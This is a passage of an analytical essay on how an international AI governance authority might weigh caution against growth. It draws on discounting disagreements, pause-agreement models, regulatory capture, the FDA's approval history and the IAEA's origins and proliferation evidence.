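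If committee members vote only on the current year's amount, and foresee how later committees will vote, the result is the plan that the median member would choose alone. A majority always prefers this plan to the result of averaging. The cycles that Jackson and Yariv found don't arise, because members don't vote on whole plans. However, *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (Millner and Heal, 2014) finds that when members can bind their successors, efficient averaging leaves everyone at least as well off as voting. Voting also doesn't help the two-member council in the MIRI draft, because two members have no median.

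A treaty is the most promising answer. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, found that a group's efficient plan is time-inconsistent but "renegotiation proof", meaning that no later change would win every member's consent. If such a change existed, the members could have included it from the start and all been better off, so the original plan would not have been efficient. A rule that amendments need everyone's agreement would therefore protect the plan. In year 50, the patient state would refuse to bring the launch forward. The MIRI draft has such a rule, but it also lets a state leave with 12 months' notice, so the impatient state could still abandon the plan.

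### How much do experts disagree?

The rates of 1% and 7% are invented, but specialists do disagree about the right rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting, asking what rate an international organisation should use for public projects whose effects last more than a century. The answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. Weitzman's survey of economists in general had a median of 3% and a range of −3% to 27%.

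These rates apply to money, and they are positive partly because future people will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less. Economists call the part that reflects patience "pure time preference". For that part, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

Most of the experts were nonetheless willing to compromise. About 92% would be comfortable with a rate between 1% and 3%, and more than three-quarters accepted 2%. A council that followed such advice could adopt one rate and keep it, though it would occasionally have to reject a plan that all its members liked. But governments may be less willing to compromise than academics answering a questionnaire, because a government that accepts a rate might have to give up years of growth.

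### Are the people on the council patient and risk-averse?

So far each government has been treated as consistent over time, which is generous because governments change. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) cites work by the economist Bård Harstad, who showed that uncertainty about staying in office can make policymakers' own plans time-inconsistent. A minister who may be out of office in three years has a reason to spend now and leave the restraint to a successor.

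Experiments on politicians give little reason to think that they are unusually careful decision-makers. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) compared the answers that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel gave in decision tasks with those of people outside politics. The politicians were more inclined to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever policy the question described as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the question framed identical outcomes as gains or losses. They also weighed present against future rewards differently from other people.

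Council members would probably rely on professional staff, but *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found similar weaknesses in employees of the World Bank and of the UK's Department for International Development, which then ran British aid. How much risk these employees would take depended on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and past spending influenced their decisions. They also read data less accurately when it conflicted with their political views. Discussion with colleagues reduced some of these biases, which is mildly encouraging for a council that deliberates.

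In the planner models, γ is fixed. For these politicians and officials, the nearest equivalent changed with the wording of the question. A pause on AI can be described as a safe way to keep what people have or as a certain loss of cures and income, and an official who accepts it under the first description might reject it and take the risk under the second. Attachment to the status quo would help preserve any limit already in force, whether strict or loose. None of the tasks involved a risk of human extinction, so it is unclear how far these habits would carry over to decisions about AI.

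### What a state can get by leaving

A state that can leave will accept a delay only while staying is worth more to it than leaving. Suppose it could get benefits worth v by leaving today, or V by waiting T years with the others. If its discount rate is ρ (rho), it stays as long as V × e^(−ρT) is at least v, so the longest delay it will accept is

T = ln(V/v)/ρ.

If waiting doubles the benefits, a state with a discount rate of 1% will wait up to 69 years, and one with a rate of 7% only about 10. If waiting adds just 25%, the limits fall to about 22 years and 3 years. An authority that needs both states can therefore wait only as long as the less willing one accepts, however patient the average member is. A threat to leave is realistic, since governments have left both the World Health Organization and the whaling commission. The other members can extend the limit by paying the reluctant state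 to stay or by making it worse off if it leaves.

How well a state does outside an agreement also depends on how the others respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The payoffs combine illustrative numbers for the value of survival, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of developing it.

| What the two countries do | Payoff |
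|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other never responds | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

If either country refuses the agreement, both race and each gets 1.0. The pause gives each country 2.5, so each would give up at most 1.5 for the inspections that make the pause safe. The inspections are necessary because a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race and gets only 1.0, so at the start a 32% chance of catching it is enough to deter cheating.

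The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to find the programme, and adequate monitoring becomes more expensive. After about 19 months, it costs more than the countries would pay, whereas the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If both countries made a verified promise to do the same safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and the agreement would last about 25 months.

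These dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts. If all that mattered was who reached that level first, this cheating would achieve little. In this model, an authority could keep these dates from arriving by also freezing the stock of computing power.

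A more dangerous technology can make the agreement weaker. Mutual restraint depends on each country's threat to resume development if the other cheats. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement can then hold only until about month 10. A very risk-averse leader would face a similar problem, because it would be even less willing to race.

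### When some developers stay outside

If the follower never joins, the leader can go slowly only for a limited time. In Gan's model, a leader that stops alone keeps its lead for 12 months, after which it must restart or fall behind. The lead lasts longer than the original six months because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader. An authority that controlled only the leading country's companies would be under the same pressure, however patient its officials were.

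In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago Harris's account of the work (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

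This matters for the outside option because a government can believe everyone would be better off without the race and still gain by joining it. Fear of catastrophe won't keep it in an authority if it thinks others will build the technology anyway. RAND also modelled competition between countries over AGI, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, believable commitments to go slower, limits on resources and a cautious public project can each help in some conditions. But when there are few competitors, giving companies more resources can make AGI safer, because each can then do more safety work without slowing down. An authority that restricted chips in such a market could therefore increase the risk it was trying to reduce. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing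 companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Common control could make AI development much slower and safer, even without benevolent leaders. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The racing laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms all human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same transition takes 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Because the rule counts only the laboratories' payoffs, the slower pace comes entirely from removing the race between them. The result assumes that the danger is very high and that safety research steadily reduces it. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals also slow down somewhat, but far less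 than under the common rule.

Waiting too long to set up common control may also make it harder to agree on a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the firms are level with each other and only slightly ahead of what is safe, they both pause until safety catches up, but if they are already far ahead of what is safe, they both race.

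## What would officials and AI companies gain from caution, and what from growth?

Governments would set the broad policy of an international AI authority, but officials would run it day to day, and they would learn much of what they know about AI from the companies they regulate. Public choice theory, a branch of economics, assumes that officials pursue their own interests about as much as other people do. They may want a bigger budget, a good next job or a clean record. They need not be corrupt, and they may care about the public, but the theory is about what they do when the public's interests conflict with their own.

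Self-interest can make officials either careless or more cautious than a planner would be. Sometimes the same official is too strict about one danger and too lax about another.

### Budgets and staff

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) is the classic account of officials who want larger budgets. A government office is often the only supplier of its service, and its staff know the cost of that service much better than the politicians who fund it do.

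Suppose the members of an AI authority would pay $100,000 a year for the first inspection of a data centre and $1,000 less for each further one, while every inspection costs $60,000. About 40 inspections would suit them best and leave them roughly $800,000 better off. But if only the officials know the true cost, they can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 inspections for $4.8 million. The members accept because they value 80 inspections at slightly more than that. The extra 40 inspections are worth about $800,000 less to the members than they cost, which cancels nearly all of the gain from the first 40.

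Such an authority would be too large, but not clearly too strict or too lax. A complete ban on large training runs would need inspectors to look for hidden chips. A licensed industry would need them too, along with people to read applications, test models and hear appeals. If licence fees paid the salaries, the authority's income would rise with the number of training runs. Officials who wanted a bigger budget would then prefer a large supervised industry to either an unregulated one or a halted one. The IAEA has a similar interest, because its statute gives it the job of promoting nuclear energy as well as inspecting it.

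The economist Roland Vaubel applied this kind of reasoning to international organisations in 1986. Voters control their governments imperfectly, and governments control international officials imperfectly, so voters' control over those officials is weaker still. Governments' control should also weaken as more states join, because each member pays a smaller share of the budget and so gains less from finding waste, must persuade more partners before anyone can act, and finds the organisation harder to understand. If this is right, staff should grow faster than membership.

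Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007), in *Staff growth in international organizations*, tested the prediction on 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001. Staff grew by an average of 3.2% a year and the number of member states by 2.5%. When they pooled all the years and organisations, a 1% increase in membership was associated with a 1.36% increase in staff. The 2003 working version gives figures for each organisation. The IAEA's staff more than tripled, from 661 in 1964 to 2,136 in 2000, while its membership rose from 82 to 130. The WHO doesn't fit the pattern, since its staff grew by about half between 1963 and 1999 while its membership grew by about two-thirds.

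This only weakly supports Niskanen. Staff and membership both rose for most of the period, so they would look related even if neither affected the other. Once the regressions allow for the common trend, the figure of 1.36 falls to about 1 or lower. The study also measures new tasks only roughly, and new tasks can require more staff whether or not officials want a bigger budget. The IAEA, for example, needed more inspectors after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Nor does the number of employees show whether their work was worth the money.

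The same data show more clearly that governments can restrain an organisation when they try. Average staff growth fell from 4.6% a year before 1985 to 1.2% afterwards, in most cases because of American influence. The US cut its contributions to some bodies and left others for a time. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt et al., 2022) likewise links the growing powers of international bodies to stronger oversight, which states introduced partly because they believed some had overstepped their mandates. Officials also differ in how much freedom they want. *More control-less agency slack?* compared eight international organisations and found that officials did not necessarily act against states' wishes when control was weak, or comply when it was strong.

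Budget-seeking should therefore be a minor problem in the MIRI draft, where two governments fund the authority and can recall the Director-General at any time. It would be more likely in an authority with 190 members. The American cuts also point to an opposite danger, since a government that dislikes an AI authority's decisions could shrink its inspectorate.

### Why companies might steer the authority

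In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, because a few large firms can organise more easily than a scattered public. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $1 billion to each of five AI companies and costs each of the world's 8 billion people $1. The public loses $8 billion, which is more than the $5 billion the companies gain. But each company would gladly spend $100 million on lawyers and lobbyists to get the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $1.

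Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, softened the theory in 1976. He argued that officials want support from the public as well as from industry, so they don't give the industry everything it wants. If he was right, companies would get the most from an AI authority when the public was paying little attention, and less after a scandal.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists features of AI that make regulatory capture easier, including rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and a large gap in knowledge between companies and regulators. Policymakers who know they lack expertise look for people who have it, and the dominant companies supply them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture doesn't require corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know so much more than they do.

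This problem would be severe for an international authority. If only a few laboratories train the most capable models, the authority would have to recruit many of its evaluators from them, and some of those evaluators would hope to go back. National AI safety institutes have tried to stay close to companies without regulating them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says this separation helps cooperation, but that a single agency with both expertise and power might write technically better rules. A licensing authority could not avoid the conflict by giving up regulation, because the people who needed the companies' help would also have to refuse them permission.

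### What captured officials would do

How regulatory capture would affect AI's pace depends on what the companies want. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) distinguish anticompetitive capture, in which firms use rules to keep rivals out, from "corrosive" capture, which weakens the rules. Under corrosive capture, an AI authority would raise its computation limits too readily or accept weak evidence of safety. Under anticompetitive capture, it might demand safety tests so expensive that only the largest companies could afford them. Those companies would welcome the tests even if they were strict.

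Companies can gain from a slow pace if it applies to all of them. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, a rule that served only their joint interest made development much slower and safer. An authority captured jointly by all three could therefore be quite careful. One captured by a single company would be much worse, because that company would want permission for its own training runs and delays for everyone else's.

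Groups other than AI companies would also have something to gain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* names schools and universities, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. They would lobby for restrictions, but mainly on AI that competes with them. An authority under this pressure could ban AI systems from giving legal advice and still allow a far more dangerous training run.

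### How to recognise capture

People often claim on thin evidence that an industry has captured its regulator. An often-cited example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly take the railways' side as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected this.

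They also criticise Stigler's method of inferring a rule's purpose from who gains by it. Nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for a winner will almost certainly find one. A safety rule that favours large AI companies might do so because they lobbied for it, or because they can afford more testing.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three pieces of evidence:

- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
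- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Hardly any case meets this standard. The closest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to air routes until it was abolished, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely leave a record of their intentions.

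They also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common. So proof that companies influenced an AI authority would not by itself show that the world would be better off without the authority.

The requirement to define the public interest would be especially hard to meet for AI. An authority that approved a system with a 2% risk of extinction could look prudent by the standard of Jones's planner, but by the standard of Growiec and Prettner's planner it could look captured by industry.

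### Rules that outlive their purpose

Officials can also go wrong without seeking anything for themselves. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* that the features that make a bureaucracy effective, such as general rules and specialised knowledge, also lead it astray. Staff may come to treat a procedure as the goal, apply one rule to cases that have little in common, or gradually accept departures from a rule because nothing bad has happened yet.

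The space shuttle Challenger is the standard example of that last habit. Engineers had found damaged seals on the booster rockets after earlier shuttle flights, but those shuttles had all returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

An AI authority could easily develop the same habit. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that twenty years will pass without a catastrophe. By then, staff would have approved many systems without a disaster, and each approval would make the next look more routine. A computation limit could also become a goal in itself. Inspectors might keep checking carefully for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP long after better algorithms had made smaller runs just as dangerous.

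Drug approval shows how a single rule can be too strict for some cases and too lenient for others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a trial result so good that a useless drug would achieve it by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. A stricter threshold keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which threshold would do patients the least total harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, compared with between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

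The working version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), reports results for 25 leading causes of death. The standard threshold was too strict for 20 of them and too loose for 5. The table shows some of these results.

| Disease | Severity, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (death) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
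| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

These numbers depend on the rough assumptions that half of all drugs that reach a trial work, every useless drug has equally bad side effects, and each disease has one average severity. The average for prostate cancer combines men whose tumours may never trouble them with men who are dying, and the dying men would presumably want a looser threshold. The FDA is also less rigid than the calculation suggests. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it can accept a greater chance of failure in drugs for patients with few other options.

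Still, the threshold has an odd origin for a rule about life and death, since Montazerhodjat and Lo trace such error limits to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm. The limits were still influential in January 2026, when *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) discussed recent FDA advice on trials that combine new results with earlier evidence. It expressed some disappointment that the agency's first suggestion for designing these trials was to match the traditional error rate.

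### The official who fears blame

Blame asymmetry occurs when an official is punished more for one kind of error than for the opposite kind. Suppose an official at an AI authority must approve or refuse a new system. If the official approves it and it does visible harm, the damage to their career is 10 on an arbitrary scale. If they refuse a system that would have been harmless and useful, the damage is only 1, because few people notice a benefit they never had.

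Let p be the chance of harm. Approval has an expected cost of 10p to the official, and refusal has an expected cost of 1 − p. The official approves if

10p < 1 − p,

which means that p must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

If the harm takes years to appear and only a quarter of it would surface during the official's term, the official's expected loss from approval falls to 2.5p. The official then approves any system with a chance of harm below 1/3.5, or about 29%, roughly three times the 9% limit for early harm. A planner who considered the harm ten times as bad as the lost benefit would keep the limit at 9% in both cases, apart from a little discounting.

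The highest chance of harm an official would accept rises further if people notice what they are missing. Patients rarely know about a drug that a company has not finished developing, but an AI system waiting for a licence already exists, and its makers can demonstrate what it does. The table shows how the limit changes if the official loses 5 instead of 1 by refusing.

| Official's loss for refusing a useful system | All harm surfaces during the term | A quarter surfaces during the term |
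|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 29% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |

Fear of blame is a particularly weak deterrent against the largest dangers. An official can't be punished much beyond losing a career, so causing a million deaths would bring little more punishment than causing a thousand. After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, so the official's own wish to stay alive would have to motivate the caution that fear of blame motivates for smaller accidents. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with a limit of 0.28%, is about thirty times as strict as even the official with a 9% limit.

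### What happened to American drug approval

The FDA's history shows why its officials might fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in many countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market because the tests were inadequate, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1962 Congress passed amendments that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The amendments also required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug. Until then, a company could sell one if the FDA did not object within sixty days.

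*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes the pressures that followed. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said that congressional hearings criticising a drug's approval had been too frequent to count, but that the agency could find none in its history about a failure to approve one. Another FDA official admitted that the agency consulted outside advisers partly to spread responsibility for its decisions. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an economic commentary from FEE, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for people who died because a drug was refused, since newspapers can't identify who would have lived.

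Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this caution in 1973. The US introduced 233 new chemical compounds as medicines in the five years before the amendments, but only 93 in the next five. Peltzman estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He suggested that Americans would probably be better off with a higher risk of another thalidomide if good drugs arrived sooner.

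The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly stable. Its defenders in the Senate objected that sales were a poor measure of a drug's value, because doctors often prescribed badly. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found a more serious weakness: Peltzman had predicted how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments and blamed the law for the entire shortfall. But thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more careful, safety tests had become more elaborate, and researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries.

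To separate these causes, they compared the US with Britain, which shared most of them but tightened its rules much less before 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the US and about a third in Britain. They estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. So Peltzman attributed too much to regulation, but its effect was still large.

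More recent evidence also suggests that regulators can be too slow. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when the US made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from weaker innovation. It also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had large net benefits. The news covered the harm from delay every day that year, so the FDA's usual reason to prefer refusal was much weaker.

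None of these estimates proves that fear of blame caused the delays. Congress wrote the 1962 rules, which would have raised costs even if officials hadn't feared blame. Fear of blame also can't explain why the FDA's threshold is too loose for five diseases in Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation. A fixed rule is the simpler explanation for that.

The FDA's change of course is the best evidence that visibility matters. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked, and dismissed Peltzman's study when he would not. Then the pharmacologist William Wardell produced detailed comparisons with Britain, naming the drugs and the patients who needed them. One FDA official who could block heart drugs had been so suspicious of the industry that no new ones won approval between 1968 and 1972. The agency had begun to remove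 such bottlenecks, and in 1974 the director of its Bureau of Drugs withdrew its earlier claims that Americans were missing nothing.

### Who complains, and about what?

Fear of criticism made the FDA strict because its loudest critics attacked its approvals. Other regulators hear mostly from the companies they regulate, and the same fear can make them lenient. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) studied this in the American state commissions that set electricity prices. It starts from surveys in which officials say they want to do a good job and be seen doing it. These answers fit poorly with both Niskanen's view that officials seek bigger budgets and Stigler's view that they can be bought.

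In Leaver's model, a regulator decides whether to be tough on an electricity company's prices. The regulator should be tough if the company's costs have fallen, but not if they have risen. The company knows its costs, but the regulator can only estimate them, and less able regulators make worse estimates. The company publicises the mistake if the regulator is wrongly tough, but keeps quiet if the regulator is wrongly generous. A less able regulator who wants to protect a professional reputation will therefore sometimes be generous to keep mistakes from being exposed, so consumers overpay even though nobody has taken a bribe.

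Leaver tested this explanation against capture by looking at the length of commissioners' terms. A longer term makes the next job less pressing, so commissioners who fear criticism should start more price reviews when costs are falling. Under capture, they should start fewer, because a bribe is worth more to a company when the commissioner will stay longer. The results supported the fear-of-criticism explanation. In the 2007 working version of Leaver's paper, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at their lowest. An extra year in the term was also associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower.

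AI companies would be in a similar position to these electricity companies. They know their systems better than any inspector could. If the authority refused a safe system, the company that made it could publish test results and bring in disappointed customers, and its home government might complain too. But the company would have a strong reason to stay quiet if the authority approved a dangerous system. Until the first serious accident, an official who wanted to avoid criticism would probably lean towards approval. After an accident, legislators and journalists would start asking about approvals, and the authority might become as strict as the FDA did after thalidomide.

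Concern for reputation can also make officials more careful about the distant future, because an agency's reputation outlasts an official's term. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argued that the agency's influence rested on its reputation for protecting the public, so its staff had good reason to guard it. In the example of late harm, if loyalty to the agency makes the official count three-quarters of the harm instead of one quarter, the limit falls from 29% to about 12%, close to the planner's 9%.

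But a regulator earns such a reputation most easily when people can see what it prevented. Kelsey became famous because other countries had approved thalidomide and seen the harm it caused. An official who correctly refused a system that would have killed everyone would have no such proof, and many people would remember only the lost income and cures. Smaller AI accidents might help the authority show why it was needed, but only if they happened in countries that were outside it or had ignored its advice.

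### Which errors to expect from an AI authority

| Source of the error | Likely to be too strict about | Likely to be too lax about |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for a larger budget | Low-risk activities that give inspectors work | Expansion of an industry whose fees pay for the staff |
| Capture by the leading AI companies | New competitors | The leading companies' own training runs |
| Capture by threatened professions | AI that does skilled work | Dangerous research that threatens no one's job |
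| Rules that outlive their purpose | Safe systems above an old limit | Dangerous systems below it |
| Fear of blame for accidents | Early, visible harm | Harm that appears after the official has left |
| Fear of complaints from companies | Little | Systems whose makers could expose a mistaken refusal |

An authority could make several of these errors at once. It might spend two years examining a medical assistant whose failures could embarrass it within months. It might then quickly approve a much larger training run by an established company, because the run met every written rule and any disaster was probably a decade away. A patient, risk-averse planner would spend longer examining the training run than the medical assistant.

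## Did the IAEA put caution before growth?

Many proposals for an AI authority are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA has inspected nuclear activity since 1957, but it also has a promotional mandate, a legal duty to spread the technology it must help keep safe. For most of its history, it encouraged nuclear power and tightened its rules only after something had gone wrong, because governments had given it few ways to do anything else.

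### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the US had atomic bombs. That year an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, concluded that bombs and peaceful nuclear energy needed the same industry and technology (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Inspectors would therefore struggle to tell a peaceful plant from the first stage of a military one. The report proposed that an international body own the dangerous plants itself.

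The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this idea to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he described the choice as one between "World Peace or World Destruction". The new authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license the rest. Even this strict design gave the authority a duty to promote peaceful uses.

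Baruch wanted punishment to be certain for violations such as running a dangerous project without a licence. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister, reports that under the UN Charter all five great powers had to agree to a punishment, so any of them could veto its own. Baruch proposed to remove the veto for these offences.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered Baruch's plan with a proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported by telegram (Smith, 1946). Gromyko's plan required the US to disarm before anyone could check that others had not begun to build. Baruch's let the US keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own programme.

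The commission adopted Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had little effect because the Security Council could not act without Soviet consent. Better drafting might not have helped, since the documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

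### The bargain behind the agency

The IAEA grew out of a much less ambitious idea, President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal that countries with nuclear technology share it for civilian use. In 1956, a conference of 82 states unanimously approved the new agency's statute.

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two objectives. The agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" the benefits that atomic energy brings to the world's health, wealth and peace. It must also ensure, so far as it can, that the assistance it gives or supervises does not serve a military purpose. Promotion comes first and covers the whole world, while the second duty covers only that assistance. The Statute does not let the IAEA decide how many reactors a country may build or how quickly.

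IAEA inspections expanded greatly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Promotion was therefore part of what it took to get countries to accept inspection. Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny* that this trade was worth making. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most supplier countries would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons found in case studies that this offer persuaded governments to join. A planner might have accepted the same trade if the technology did not itself create too many new nuclear powers.

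### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's aid to member states. The agency's Technical Cooperation programme provides equipment, training and expert advice, and is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Much of this aid goes to medicine and farming. According to Miller's summary of the study, states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA help with the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel. This finding is uncomfortable for an agency that has a duty to prevent military use of its assistance.

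Most nuclear aid passes directly between governments. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral aid agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries receiving aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

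Two cases show how this can happen. Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor supplied by Canada. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly practised extracting plutonium from fuel pellets irradiated in a research reactor that the US had exported when the two countries were allies.

The main difficulty is working out what caused what. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign agreements for civilian aid, and an industrial country can more easily build both power stations and weapons. Miller studied power reactors instead of agreements and used regressions to allow for such differences between countries. The raw figures, for 1954 to 2000, depend heavily on when an energy programme is counted as starting.

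| Start of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, without an energy programme | With one |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| First reactor under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

The higher figure in the second row comes from only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). One of the doubtful cases is Iran, whose reactor project had stopped when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

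Once Miller accounts for income and industrial capacity, the estimate in the second row shrinks to 40% higher odds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine models, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of seeking a bomb.

Among countries that sought nuclear weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is in the second group because it never had a working power programme. Moving it to the first would raise that group's success rate from 44% to 50% and lower the second group's from 38% to 29%. The think tank CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that governments hide their weapons programmes, successes are few, and recoding a handful of events can change a study's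 conclusion.

Miller gives political reasons why the link is weak. A country with an energy programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and it has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

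These studies contradict each other less than they seem to. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor, so Fuhrmann and Miller are partly measuring different things. Brown and Kaplow's result also concerns one sensitive kind of help. Together, the studies give more reason to worry about fuel-cycle technology than about power stations.

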